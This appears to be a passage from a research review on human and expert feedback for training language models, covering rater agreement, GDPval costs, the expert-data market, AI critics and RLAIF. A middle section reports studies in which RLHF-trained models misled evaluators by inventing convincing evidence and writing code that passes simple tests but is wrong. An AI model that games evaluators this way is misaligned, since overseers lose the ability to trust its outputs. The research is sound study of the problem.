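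An average rating is not necessarily a bad target just because, as Jafari and colleagues object, it reflects no psychiatrist's actual judgment. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that the average reward across different types of user is the right objective. If half of all patients need direction, half need exploration, and the chatbot cannot tell which is which, the mixed reply does the most good on average. A chatbot that could find out what each patient needs would do better, because it could earn a 4 from every patient.

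The argument for averaging is much weaker if the two clinicians are making rival predictions about the same patient. If the directive clinician is right, the mixed reply earns a 3 when a 4 was possible, and learning more about the patient would not make the exploratory clinician's mistake useful. It is unclear from the psychiatrists' marks which situation applies. B said that the same response might be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, and that two raters might imagine different people. At least some of the disagreement may therefore come from missing information about the user.

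### What more psychiatrists could settle

Jafari and colleagues claim that neither averaging ratings nor adding annotators can resolve this systematic disagreement. Whether they are right depends on what a developer wants to know.

More raters can make an average more reliable, since the correlation for the average of k raters is V / (V + W/k). Averaging three psychiatrists' ratings raises the pooled figure from 0.269 to 0.525. If further psychiatrists resembled these three, a total of 11 would raise it to 0.80, though the boundaries factor would need 42 to reach that level. *Better Together*, a study of a rubric for judging intelligence reports, found a similar improvement in practice, with a reliability of 0.498 for the average of two raters and 0.897 for the average of fifteen.

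A developer can also remove constant differences in strictness without hiring anyone. If C rates some responses on boundaries and A rates the others, C's will look about 1.7 points worse just because C is stricter. Subtracting each psychiatrist's own average mark corrects this, and so does having the same psychiatrist compare both responses in a pair. But if C ranks a response higher because it contains an explicit reminder, and A ranks it lower because the reminder sounds cold, neither correction resolves the disagreement.

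A larger panel would also show how common each outlook is. One of the three psychiatrists held C's view of disclaimers, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. A developer might reasonably treat a view held by 1% of psychiatrists as an outlier, but a view held by a third of them reflects a real division in the profession. All three had trained in the United States, so a panel that included psychiatrists trained elsewhere might reveal outlooks that none of them held. Each also rated every response only once, so the study can't distinguish lasting differences in judgment from passing inconsistency.

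Adding more psychiatrists cannot show that one standard is right. If 50 directive and 50 exploratory clinicians rated the replies in the example, the averages would still be 2.5, 2.5 and 3.0. Part of the dispute is factual, such as whether people who receive a blunt referral go on to see a doctor, and a developer could investigate this by following up with users. Even if they agreed on the facts, people could disagree about how much independence to leave a distressed user. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical outlook before they start rating and keeping the ratings for each outlook separate. They also suggest sending the most disputed kinds of response for human review.

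### Clinicians who agreed on a narrower standard

Other clinicians have agreed much more often. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six psychologists, counsellors and therapists judged 90 simulated chatbot conversations with users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation using a 30-item form about specific behaviours, and their alpha was 0.77.

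This is strong evidence that raters can agree well in mental health, even when the subject is suicide. Agreement was much lower in an earlier round of the same project, in which 15 clinicians gave matching ratings only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the question (*VERA-MH Concept Paper*, 2025). *VERA-MH* (2026) partly credits the later results to narrower questions and a flow structure that determines which questions apply. The form also settled the dispute between A and C in C's favour, because it counts failing to remind users that they are talking to an AI as "suboptimal".

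Several other differences could have raised agreement. The clinicians saw whole conversations of up to 20 turns instead of isolated replies, so they had more information about the user. The conversations also ranged from no risk to immediate risk, and such a wide range tends to raise alpha. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the form, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Jafari and colleagues warn that agreement after long calibration may reflect conformity to a group instead of independent judgment. A high alpha shows that clinicians can apply a shared standard, but whoever writes the form still chooses that standard.

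In about a quarter of cases, one of the three clinicians disagreed with the other two. The most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

Less prescriptive judgments seem to fall in between. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. If half the responses were desirable, that would be a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54. Ordinary annotators agreed about as often when judging summaries (72%) and InstructGPT's responses (73%), though the tasks were very different.

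### Training a model to match one expert

If experts hold incompatible standards, a developer could train a model to follow one expert's standards. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* with nine experts in language technology and IT who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. The researchers adapted the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to predict each expert's scores, and counted only exact matches as correct.

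Without any information about the experts, the model matched 16% of their scores on average. Fine-tuning on a small set of an expert's scores raised this to 33%. Model editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a model's parameters, reached 29% using a few of the expert's scores and a description of the expert's background. Adding the expert's written criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. The largest drop was from 32% to 18%.

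Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they cannot fully put into words. The experts also wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have described a tidier method than the one they used. However, these results come from one small model and an editing method that researchers mostly use to change stored facts, so they do not show that a stronger model would fail to use the same criteria given in a prompt. In Bentley and colleagues' study, four AI judges that used the clinicians' form matched the clinicians' majority view with an alpha of 0.77 to 0.82. Those clinicians had used the form to make their judgments, whereas Lin's experts had to reconstruct their criteria.

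An individual expert's scores can also change over time. Lin and colleagues asked experts to rescore some of the proposals about three months later. The scores stayed the same in 37.5% of cases, fell by a point in 25% and rose by a point in 37.5%. All three figures are multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been as small as eight scores, which would be too few to estimate how fast experts change their minds. Two rounds of scoring also cannot distinguish a lasting change of standard from ordinary inconsistency. If the shifts are typical, a model that perfectly reproduced an expert's first scores would match fewer than half of the later ones.

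## The cost of expert judgment in GDPval

The three psychiatrists rated single chatbot replies. A finished piece of professional work, such as a twenty-page memo on a supply contract, takes much longer to judge, and developers rarely publish how long. OpenAI published the time for GDPval, a benchmark that tests models on tasks from 44 occupations. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare models' work with other professionals' work, without telling them which was which.

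GDPval is an evaluation, so its costs are only an estimate of what training data would cost. But the work is very similar, because each judgment is in effect a preference label, and Patwardhan and colleagues call the experts' role "analogous to standard data-labeling pipelines". According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the company trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval, and its performance improved.

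### Seven hours to do a task and nearly two to judge it

The occupations come from nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. They include lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers, film editors and private detectives. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each occupation. Most tasks come with reference files. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces a task in which a technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page stage plan that shows every microphone, amplifier and monitor and lists where each signal goes.

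The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years of experience in their occupation and 14 on average. Applicants went through an interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted about one in ten. Each task went through an average of five human reviews.

On the 220 published tasks, a professional needed an average of 404 minutes per task, or nearly seven hours. At the median wage for each occupation, that work costs $361 per task. The times are the task writers' estimates, which other experts checked. The paper also lists a mean of 9.5 hours and a median of 5 hours for the same tasks, and does not explain why the two means differ.

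Experts took more than an hour on average to judge a pair. Their first judgment on a given task took 109 minutes, which costs $86 at median wages. OpenAI's software recorded these times, so they are more reliable than the estimates for doing the tasks. Judging is easier than doing, as RLHF assumes, but in GDPval it still took about a quarter as long.

Grading time adds up because every new model needs new judgments. OpenAI sampled three responses to each of the 220 tasks from each model and had three experts judge each response. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or 1,980 hours at one hour each. Professionals needed about 1,480 hours to produce all 220 human deliverables, which OpenAI could reuse for every model it tested.

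### How often the experts agreed

Patwardhan and colleagues score an expert's verdict as 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the human's was better and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts with scores H₁ and H₂,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

so a tie and a win count as half agreement. The average was 71%, about the same as for the ordinary annotators who judged short summaries and InstructGPT's responses, although their figures give no half credit for ties. Experts who spent over an hour on a comparison were thus no more consistent than people comparing short texts.

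Some of the 71% is due to chance. Two experts who chose at random among the three verdicts would score 56%. Chance agreement is higher when one side usually wins. GPT-4o beat the professionals only 12.5% of the time, and two experts who picked its work at random that often, with no ties, would agree 78% of the time. This may partly explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models. The paper attributes that pattern to their work being easier to tell from a professional's. It gives no chance-corrected figure, on the grounds that the usual statistics are less suited to ordered scores, but weighted kappa is designed for them.

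The experts may also have guessed which work came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

In a follow-up check, OpenAI showed other experts GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human version and asked how serious the failure was. In about 23% of ratings, the second expert preferred GPT-5's work. The real rate of disagreement could be higher, since the form invited experts to disagree with an earlier verdict, and knowing that verdict may have influenced them.

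In their written reasons, the experts mostly cited visible faults. For GPT-5, they mentioned missing content in 5.4% of all samples, broken formatting in 5.1% and factual errors in 2.2%. Factual errors may have been rare, or the experts may have missed some, since they are harder to find than a missing page.

### Replacing the experts with a model

OpenAI also built an automatic grader from GPT-5. It receives the request, the reference files, two deliverables and a rubric, and picks the better deliverable. Its choice matched an expert's 66% of the time, which Patwardhan and colleagues describe as only 5 percentage points below the rate at which experts agreed with each other.

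The automatic grader trails a perfect grader by more than that. If experts disagree only because of random error and never declare a tie, the calculation used for Stiennon and colleagues' annotators implies that each expert is right about 82% of the time. A perfect grader would therefore agree with an individual expert about 82% of the time, 16 points more than the automatic grader did. On the same assumptions, the automatic grader is right about 75% of the time. It also agreed with experts less often on work by OpenAI's most capable models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own responses. OpenAI said at the time that the grader was not reliable enough to replace experts.

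Outside OpenAI, model judges have replaced the expert graders. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs its own version of the benchmark, in which models compete against each other. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the June 2026 version replaced a single model judge with a rotating panel of three. Using model judges makes it affordable to rank dozens of models, but the ranking's accuracy depends on how well the judges' preferences match those of professionals.

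Models have also improved a lot since the first results. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models Patwardhan and colleagues originally tested, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. When models win or tie this often, comparisons with professionals reveal less about which model is best. The alternative is to compare strong models with each other, which is harder. In Artificial Analysis' November 2026 ranking, the top three models are within 10 points of each other, and each rating has a margin of error of at least 25 points. A 10-point lead predicts a win rate of about 51%.

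### A collection as large as Llama 2's

Meta collected 1,418,091 preference labels for Llama 2. The table estimates the working time and cost of collecting the same number if each label took as long as a comparison in GDPval. A person-year is 2,080 hours, a standard full-time year in US labour statistics. The hourly wages are GDPval's minimum rate of $40, the $47 implied by its reported cost of $86 for 109 minutes, and an assumed $100 for senior specialists.

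| Time per label | Person-years | At $40 an hour | At $47 an hour | At $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 680 | $57 million | $67 million | $142 million |
| 109 minutes | 1,240 | $103 million | $122 million | $258 million |

The $47 rate uses wage data from May 2024, so it is a little out of date. Patwardhan and colleagues also warn that median wages probably understate what such experienced people cost.

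An expert who already knows the reference files will judge a second pair faster. Ranking several deliverables together also saves time, because a ranking of four gives labels for six pairs. If ranking four took twice as long as comparing two, each label would take 36 minutes and the whole collection about 410 person-years. However, the six labels would share the same misreadings, so they would be less useful than six independent ones.

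Other factors would raise the cost of these labels. Llama 2's annotators also wrote a prompt for each label, and the table includes no time for writing or reviewing tasks. Vendors add a margin. Training pairs usually come from similar versions of one model, so comparing them may be harder than comparing a model's work with a person's. Collecting three opinions on each pair, as OpenAI did, would triple every figure in the table.

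### The market for expert training data

Mercor, founded in 2023, hires professionals to produce training data for AI developers. In July 2026, The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reported, citing financial documents, that the company's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of the year. This was 70% more than in all of 2025, so average monthly revenue had more than tripled. About 91% of the revenue came from developers of foundation models, and Mercor names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its largest customers.

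Mercor passes about two-thirds of its gross revenue on to its contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. A developer therefore pays about $1.50 for each dollar that reaches an expert, which would raise the $122 million in the table to about $183 million.

By August, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 a day per contractor, or less than three hours of work at $47 an hour, so many of them probably work part-time or irregularly. Mercor has kept growing. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that its revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* describes plans to open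 an office in Asia and sell to Chinese developers.

Besides preference labels, these professionals write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model or a person can use to score responses. For GDPval's automatic grader, one expert wrote each rubric, a second expert from the occupation reviewed it, a model suggested improvements, and an expert checked every revision. A newer product is the training environment, a simulated piece of software in which a model attempts a task and learns from whether it succeeds. Mercor announced in July 2026 that it was buying Deeptune, which designs such environments. According to 茄子, some researchers expect environments to replace human feedback for some purposes, while Mercor maintains that fields such as law will still need human experts.

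### Whether rising spending means that human data is no bottleneck

The growth of this market seems to contradict the idea that human judgment limits training. Developers want more of this judgment and can pay for it, and tens of thousands of professionals have signed up to provide it. A large developer could even afford expert labels for a collection the size of Llama 2's. The estimated $122 million is about a month of Mercor's payments to contractors, at $4 million a day. The 2.6 million hours of work would come to 86 hours for each of Mercor's 30,000 contractors, although only some of them would know the right field.

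However, total spending does not show how many judgments developers get for their money, because it rises both when they buy more hours and when each hour costs more. Mercor's revenue also comes from rubrics, environments and evaluations, and The Information's figures do not show how much came from preference labels.

The cost of judging also grows with the number of outputs people judge, and outputs have become very cheap to produce. Patwardhan and colleagues report that GPT-5 did the tasks 90 times faster and 474 times more cheaply than professionals, which works out at about 4.5 minutes and $0.76 per deliverable. A pair of deliverables therefore costs about $1.50 to produce and $86 to judge, or 57 times as much. Doubling the number of deliverables would cost a developer another $1.50 per original pair, but having experts judge the additional ones would cost another $86.

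Checking also removes most of the time saved when a professional uses the model at work. The paper considers someone who reviews GPT-5's attempt and redoes the task whenever the attempt falls short. With a win rate of 39%, the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

compared with 404 minutes without the model. The speed-up falls from 90 times to 1.12 times.

In RLHF, experts would judge only the sample of outputs used to train the reward model, so the number of labels depends on how often the reward model needs new ones. A small round of labeling is cheap. Gao and colleagues' reward models barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. At GDPval's rates, that many comparisons would cost $172,000, and 100 full-time experts could finish them in about a week. Gao and colleagues' labels came from a model and were always consistent, so experts who agree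 71% of the time would have to provide more comparisons.

Larger rounds of comparisons are hard to finish quickly. Llama 2's largest weekly batch had 249,356 comparisons. At 109 minutes each, completing them in one 40-hour week would take about 11,300 qualified experts. With 1,000 experts, the batch would take about 11 weeks. Meanwhile, the developer would have to pause training or let the policy move away from the responses under review. More money can shorten the wait only if enough qualified people are available at the same time.

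This gives developers a reason to spend on rubrics and environments, because they can reuse each one for any number of outputs. Suppose an expert team needs six hours to write and check a rubric for one task, and training samples 64 responses to it. Experts would need 58 hours to judge those responses in 32 pairs. The rubric would take less expert time than judging four pairs, and the developer could use it again on the next version of the model. But a model has to apply the rubric, and even with rubrics from experts, OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with experts less often than experts agreed with each other.

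## Evaluators who approved wrong answers in the QuALITY and APPS experiments

The experts who judged professional work for GDPval agreed with each other 71% of the time, but the tasks have no answer key, so nobody knows how often they were right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used tasks with answer keys. They trained two small language models with RLHF, asked people whether the models' answers were correct, and checked their judgments against the answer keys. People approved more of the models' answers after RLHF than before, although the models' accuracy had hardly improved.

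The experiment separates true correctness (whether an answer is right), human approval (whether a person with limited time believes it is right) and training reward (the automatic score that the policy learns to maximise). When a policy exploits a flaw in the reward model, for example by writing answers far longer than any that annotators had judged, people can often see that the result is bad. But if the reward model learned its flaw from people, exploiting it may mislead them too, and human evaluation would then show an improvement that isn't real.

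### Two tasks with known answers

QuALITY is a reading test with passages that average about 5,000 tokens. The researchers gave the model a question with two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and had it choose one and argue for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had established which answer was correct. APPS is a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

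Wen and colleagues trained Llama 2 for QuALITY and DeepSeek-Coder for APPS, both with 7 billion parameters. For QuALITY, they used two reward models. The task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments from the same reading test. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two chatbots. APPS had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded DeepSeek-Coder whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

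Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, evaluated answers to the reading questions, and 10 students with Python experience evaluated the programs. The freelancers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Freelancers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. After a trial round, the researchers had dropped 10 of 45 freelancers and 10 of 20 students, including people who agreed blindly with the model.

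The table compares verdicts on each model's outputs before and after RLHF. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Approval of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
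| APPS, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

Evaluators might simply have become more lenient, approving more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The table allows a check. If the share of correct outputs stays the same, then, as a share of all outputs,

rise in wrong approvals = (rise in approval + rise in error rate) / 2

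For programs, this gives (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or about 14 points, so almost all the additional approvals went to wrong programs. With the general reward, wrong approvals account for 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approvals. With the task-specific reward, wrong approvals rose by 10.8 points, more than total approvals did, because evaluators also rejected more of the correct answers.

Most evaluators made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. On QuALITY, the error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward and 76% with the general one. On APPS, it rose for 90%. Evaluators also tried at least as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY questions in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs in APPS (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

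### How the wrong answers got through

Before RLHF, the QuALITY model's wrong answers were often easy to spot because it invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, it defended the same answer throughout, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it made up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

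After RLHF, the programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one example, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test an evaluator tried. The program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but passed every test the evaluator wrote.

This worked because of how the students tested programs. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs. The two-test reward was based on this finding. Its correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, not far below the 0.63 between one student's verdicts and another's, and higher than the 0.49 for true correctness.

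The students therefore agreed with each other more than they agreed with the truth. If their mistakes had been independent, the correlation between two students would have been the product of each one's correlation with the truth, 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24. The actual correlation was much higher, which means that they tended to make the same mistakes. A majority vote among more such students would help little, because most of them would miss the same bug. The earlier estimate of how often a majority of Stiennon and colleagues' annotators was right assumed that mistakes were independent.

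### Short deadlines and an unusual training setup

At an ordinary reading speed, a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes, so evaluators with three minutes could look for a quotation but not read the story. The people who supplied the correct answers had as much time as they wanted. The experiment therefore shows how people judge when hurried, which is common in practice, and Wen and colleagues leave open how more capable evaluators would have done. The programming result is also partly due to the choice of reward. Rewarding a policy for passing two simple tests gives it no incentive to pass the rest, whereas a reward model trained on preference labels might have had other flaws.

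A later replication by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found more serious problems. They inspected the original code after noticing that their retrained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage, before passing it to the policy. GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the story at all. The policy usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, so learning to argue persuasively was almost the only way for the policy to score higher.

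Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward, giving both models the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, they did not see the original pattern of accuracy falling while the reward rose, so the change of model or prompts must have mattered as well.

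*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who lack the time to check a long article. The second point is reasonable for the reward model, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the policy, because a developer who wanted correct answers would not train a model on questions it cannot answer.

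The replication weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, at least for QuALITY. The human results still stand, since people did approve many more wrong answers after the flawed training. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that their improved model still got wrong were easier or harder to catch. They also did not retrain the programming model, but they found that roughly a third of its prompts were cut short, and they suggest that its 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense code.

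Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. Two other papers find the same pattern. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%, but it also made four kinds of misleading language more common on the Marketplace benchmark, including unverified claims and weasel words. *RLHS* (2025) attributes such problems to asking people for feedback before they know how a response will turn out, and proposes that they judge it with hindsight. For example, a client can rate a memo on a supply contract more accurately after the other side has responded to the termination notice.

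### Model-written critiques of code

One answer to these problems is to have AI help people judge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to read a question and a program and comment on possible mistakes. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one, so that the location of these mistakes was known. They then rated critiques of the altered code, including whether each critique identified the bug, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

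CriticGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. The contractors reported a median of five years of Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique, so allowing more than Wen and colleagues' ten minutes would not necessarily have kept the students from approving wrong answers. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors scored lower mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and then because they lacked knowledge of particular software libraries and the bugs were difficult.

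Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of naturally occurring bugs to human critiques 63% of the time. This test used only bugs that an earlier rater had noticed, so it left out the bugs that matter most here, those the rater had missed.

The critic also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. When contractors edited its critiques, they found more of the serious problems than they did alone and included fewer false ones than the critic did. But these teams were no more thorough than the critic by itself. Contractors often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so their main contribution was to remove errors.

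McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critique identified a problem, a second person reviewed the response with the critique and, in 24% of cases, reported a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of "flawless" responses similarly poorly.

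The two percentages are hard to compare because the first covers only responses that the critic had flagged. If the critic flagged a quarter of all responses, including every one that an unaided reviewer would have marked down, then unaided reviewers would also have marked down 24% of the flagged responses. In that case, the critic would have been useful for choosing what to recheck, but its critiques would not have improved anyone's judgment. Some reviewers may also have believed in problems the critic made up, and these responses had no known answers to check against.

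The inserted bugs are stronger evidence because the locations of the mistakes were known. But McAleese and colleagues did not train a new policy on the assisted judgments, which would have been expensive. They warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones, which could make RLHF worse. The programs were also short, whereas real bugs can span many files.

### The reference labels in Skywork-Reward-V2

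In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined human and model judgments on a much larger scale. They collected 40 million existing preference pairs, then filtered and corrected them using a smaller set of careful human labels. They also compared four labelling methods by relabelling pairs from the human-labelled set and measuring how often each method matched the original label. They counted a pair as objective if its label was not controversial.

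| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Models with human curation and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

In the last method, the models also saw similar pairs that people had already labelled. People with no AI tools appeared to be wrong on 19% of objective pairs, compared with 7% for the best combined method.

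But the reference labels were themselves human judgments, made by Liu and colleagues' own annotators, who could use search engines and leading AI models. The annotators had to search for questions of fact and check code by asking a model to run it, but they always made the final decision. To save time, models also checked many of the objective pairs beforehand. The 81% therefore measures how often people without tools agreed with people who had them. When the two disagreed about a fact, the people with tools were probably right more often, but the percentage would have been just as low if the tools had led them to the wrong verdict.

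The comparison also favours the combined methods in two ways. Models helped produce both these methods' labels and the reference labels, so the two sets may share mistakes. The retrieved examples came from the same carefully labelled set as the reference labels, so they could teach the models the reference annotators' habits as well as their knowledge. Retrieval raised agreement from 77% to 84% even on subjective pairs, where no fact settles the matter, and much of this gain probably came from matching the annotators' standard more closely.

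Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment that does not depend on agreement with the reference labels. They had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of help, and used each set to improve the same reward model, which initially averaged 71.0 on standard benchmarks. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average by 0.4 points. Labels made with model-written notes on what to look for in each pair raised it by 1.1 points, and labels made with the full set of tools raised it by 3.2.

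Liu and colleagues had found beforehand that results from the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 could therefore be noise, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. The larger gain is reasonable evidence that the tools made the labels more accurate, because some of the benchmarks, such as mathematics and coding problems, have answers that a program can check. The evidence is not conclusive, because the average also includes benchmarks of general preferences, and models supplied many of the benchmark labels. An assistant that pulled annotators towards the preferences of other models could also raise those scores.

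### When help raises agreement but not accuracy

An invented example shows how agreement and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Suppose two lawyers check whether memos cite a precedent correctly. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so they agree on 68% of memos (0.8² + 0.2²). They then receive an assistant that is right 85% of the time, and each accepts its verdict on nine memos out of ten, whether or not it is right. Each lawyer's accuracy becomes

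0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78

while their agreement rises to 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). A developer who measured only agreement would think that the labels had improved, although each lawyer now makes slightly more mistakes. The assistant is more accurate than the lawyers, but they reject it at random instead of when it is wrong.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found this kind of excessive trust in fact-checking. Raters who saw the assistant's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the items the assistant got wrong. Raters who saw only search results, or a debate between two sides, did not do worse on those items, but they did no better on the others, and they may have ignored what they were shown. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who receive a persuasive explanation of the answer may always defer to the assistant, in which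 case human review adds nothing.

Whether an assistant improves raters' overall accuracy depends on how often it is right. Suppose it raises their accuracy by 10 points on items it gets right and lowers their accuracy by 30 points on items it gets wrong. Overall accuracy then rises by 2 points if the assistant is right 80% of the time (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30), but falls by 2 points if it is right 70% of the time. An assistant that helps raters judge ordinary chat responses could therefore make them less accurate on intricate tasks, where it makes more mistakes.

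Training could make this worse if the assistant and the policy come from the same family of models. They may have the same blind spots, and RLHF would then reward the policy for the errors that neither the assistant nor the rater notices. Where automatic checks of correctness are available, they can supply the reward without a rater. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for true correctness, accuracy rose and the wrong answers misled people much less.

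For tasks without such a check, a developer can borrow McAleese and colleagues' method and plant known errors. A lawyer could add an overruled precedent to some of the memos, and other lawyers could review them with and without the assistant. The developer should also include sound memos for which the assistant reports a false problem, to measure how often the reviewers believe it. This test costs far less than having experts establish the right verdict on every memo, but planted errors may not resemble a model's own. In McAleese and colleagues' data, the inserted bugs were more severe on average than the natural ones and harder for people to find.

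## SALMON and the use of written principles in place of human labels

Preference labels rarely include the reason for the annotator's choice. A developer can instead write down what makes a response good and have a model compare responses using those criteria. A law firm that wants memos to open with their conclusion would need to write one sentence instead of collecting hundreds of rankings. Researchers call training on the model's comparisons reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

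Before SALMON, Anthropic tried using written principles in place of human labels to make a chatbot harmless. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 principles for judging whether a response is harmful. Under one of them, the model must choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

The principles replaced human data in two stages. In the first stage, a model that already followed instructions answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. It then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, each time following a randomly chosen principle, and the rewritten answers served as demonstrations. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of responses under a randomly chosen principle, and a reward model learned from its choices.

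People still supplied much of the data. The model made 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, but people made another 135,296 for helpfulness, or 43% of the total. People also wrote 42,496 of the prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, and the starting model had learned to be helpful from human labels.

Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities, and it was almost never evasive. But the test favoured the chatbot trained with principles, because Bai and colleagues had told the crowdworkers to prefer a response that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The human harmlessness labels came from an earlier project, in which annotators had often rewarded evasion. The comparison therefore can't show that the model labelled more accurately than people. It does show a practical advantage of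 written principles, because a few new sentences could change the standard for the AI labels, while the human labels still reflected the old one.

With too much training, the chatbot became harsh or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. When the model reasoned before choosing, it gave one response a probability close to 1, so they also capped the probabilities used as labels at 60%. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on a 60% label learns a gap of 0.41 between the two responses' scores, compared with 4.6 for a 99% label.

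### What AI labels cost and how well they work

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared human and AI labels more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They used the same datasets to train one policy on human labels and another on labels from a large language model, PaLM 2 Large. Human evaluators then judged the results.

On summaries of Reddit posts, the policy trained on AI labels beat a model with only supervised fine-tuning 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. In conversations about harmful topics, evaluators rated 88% of responses harmless after training on AI labels and 76% after training on human labels.

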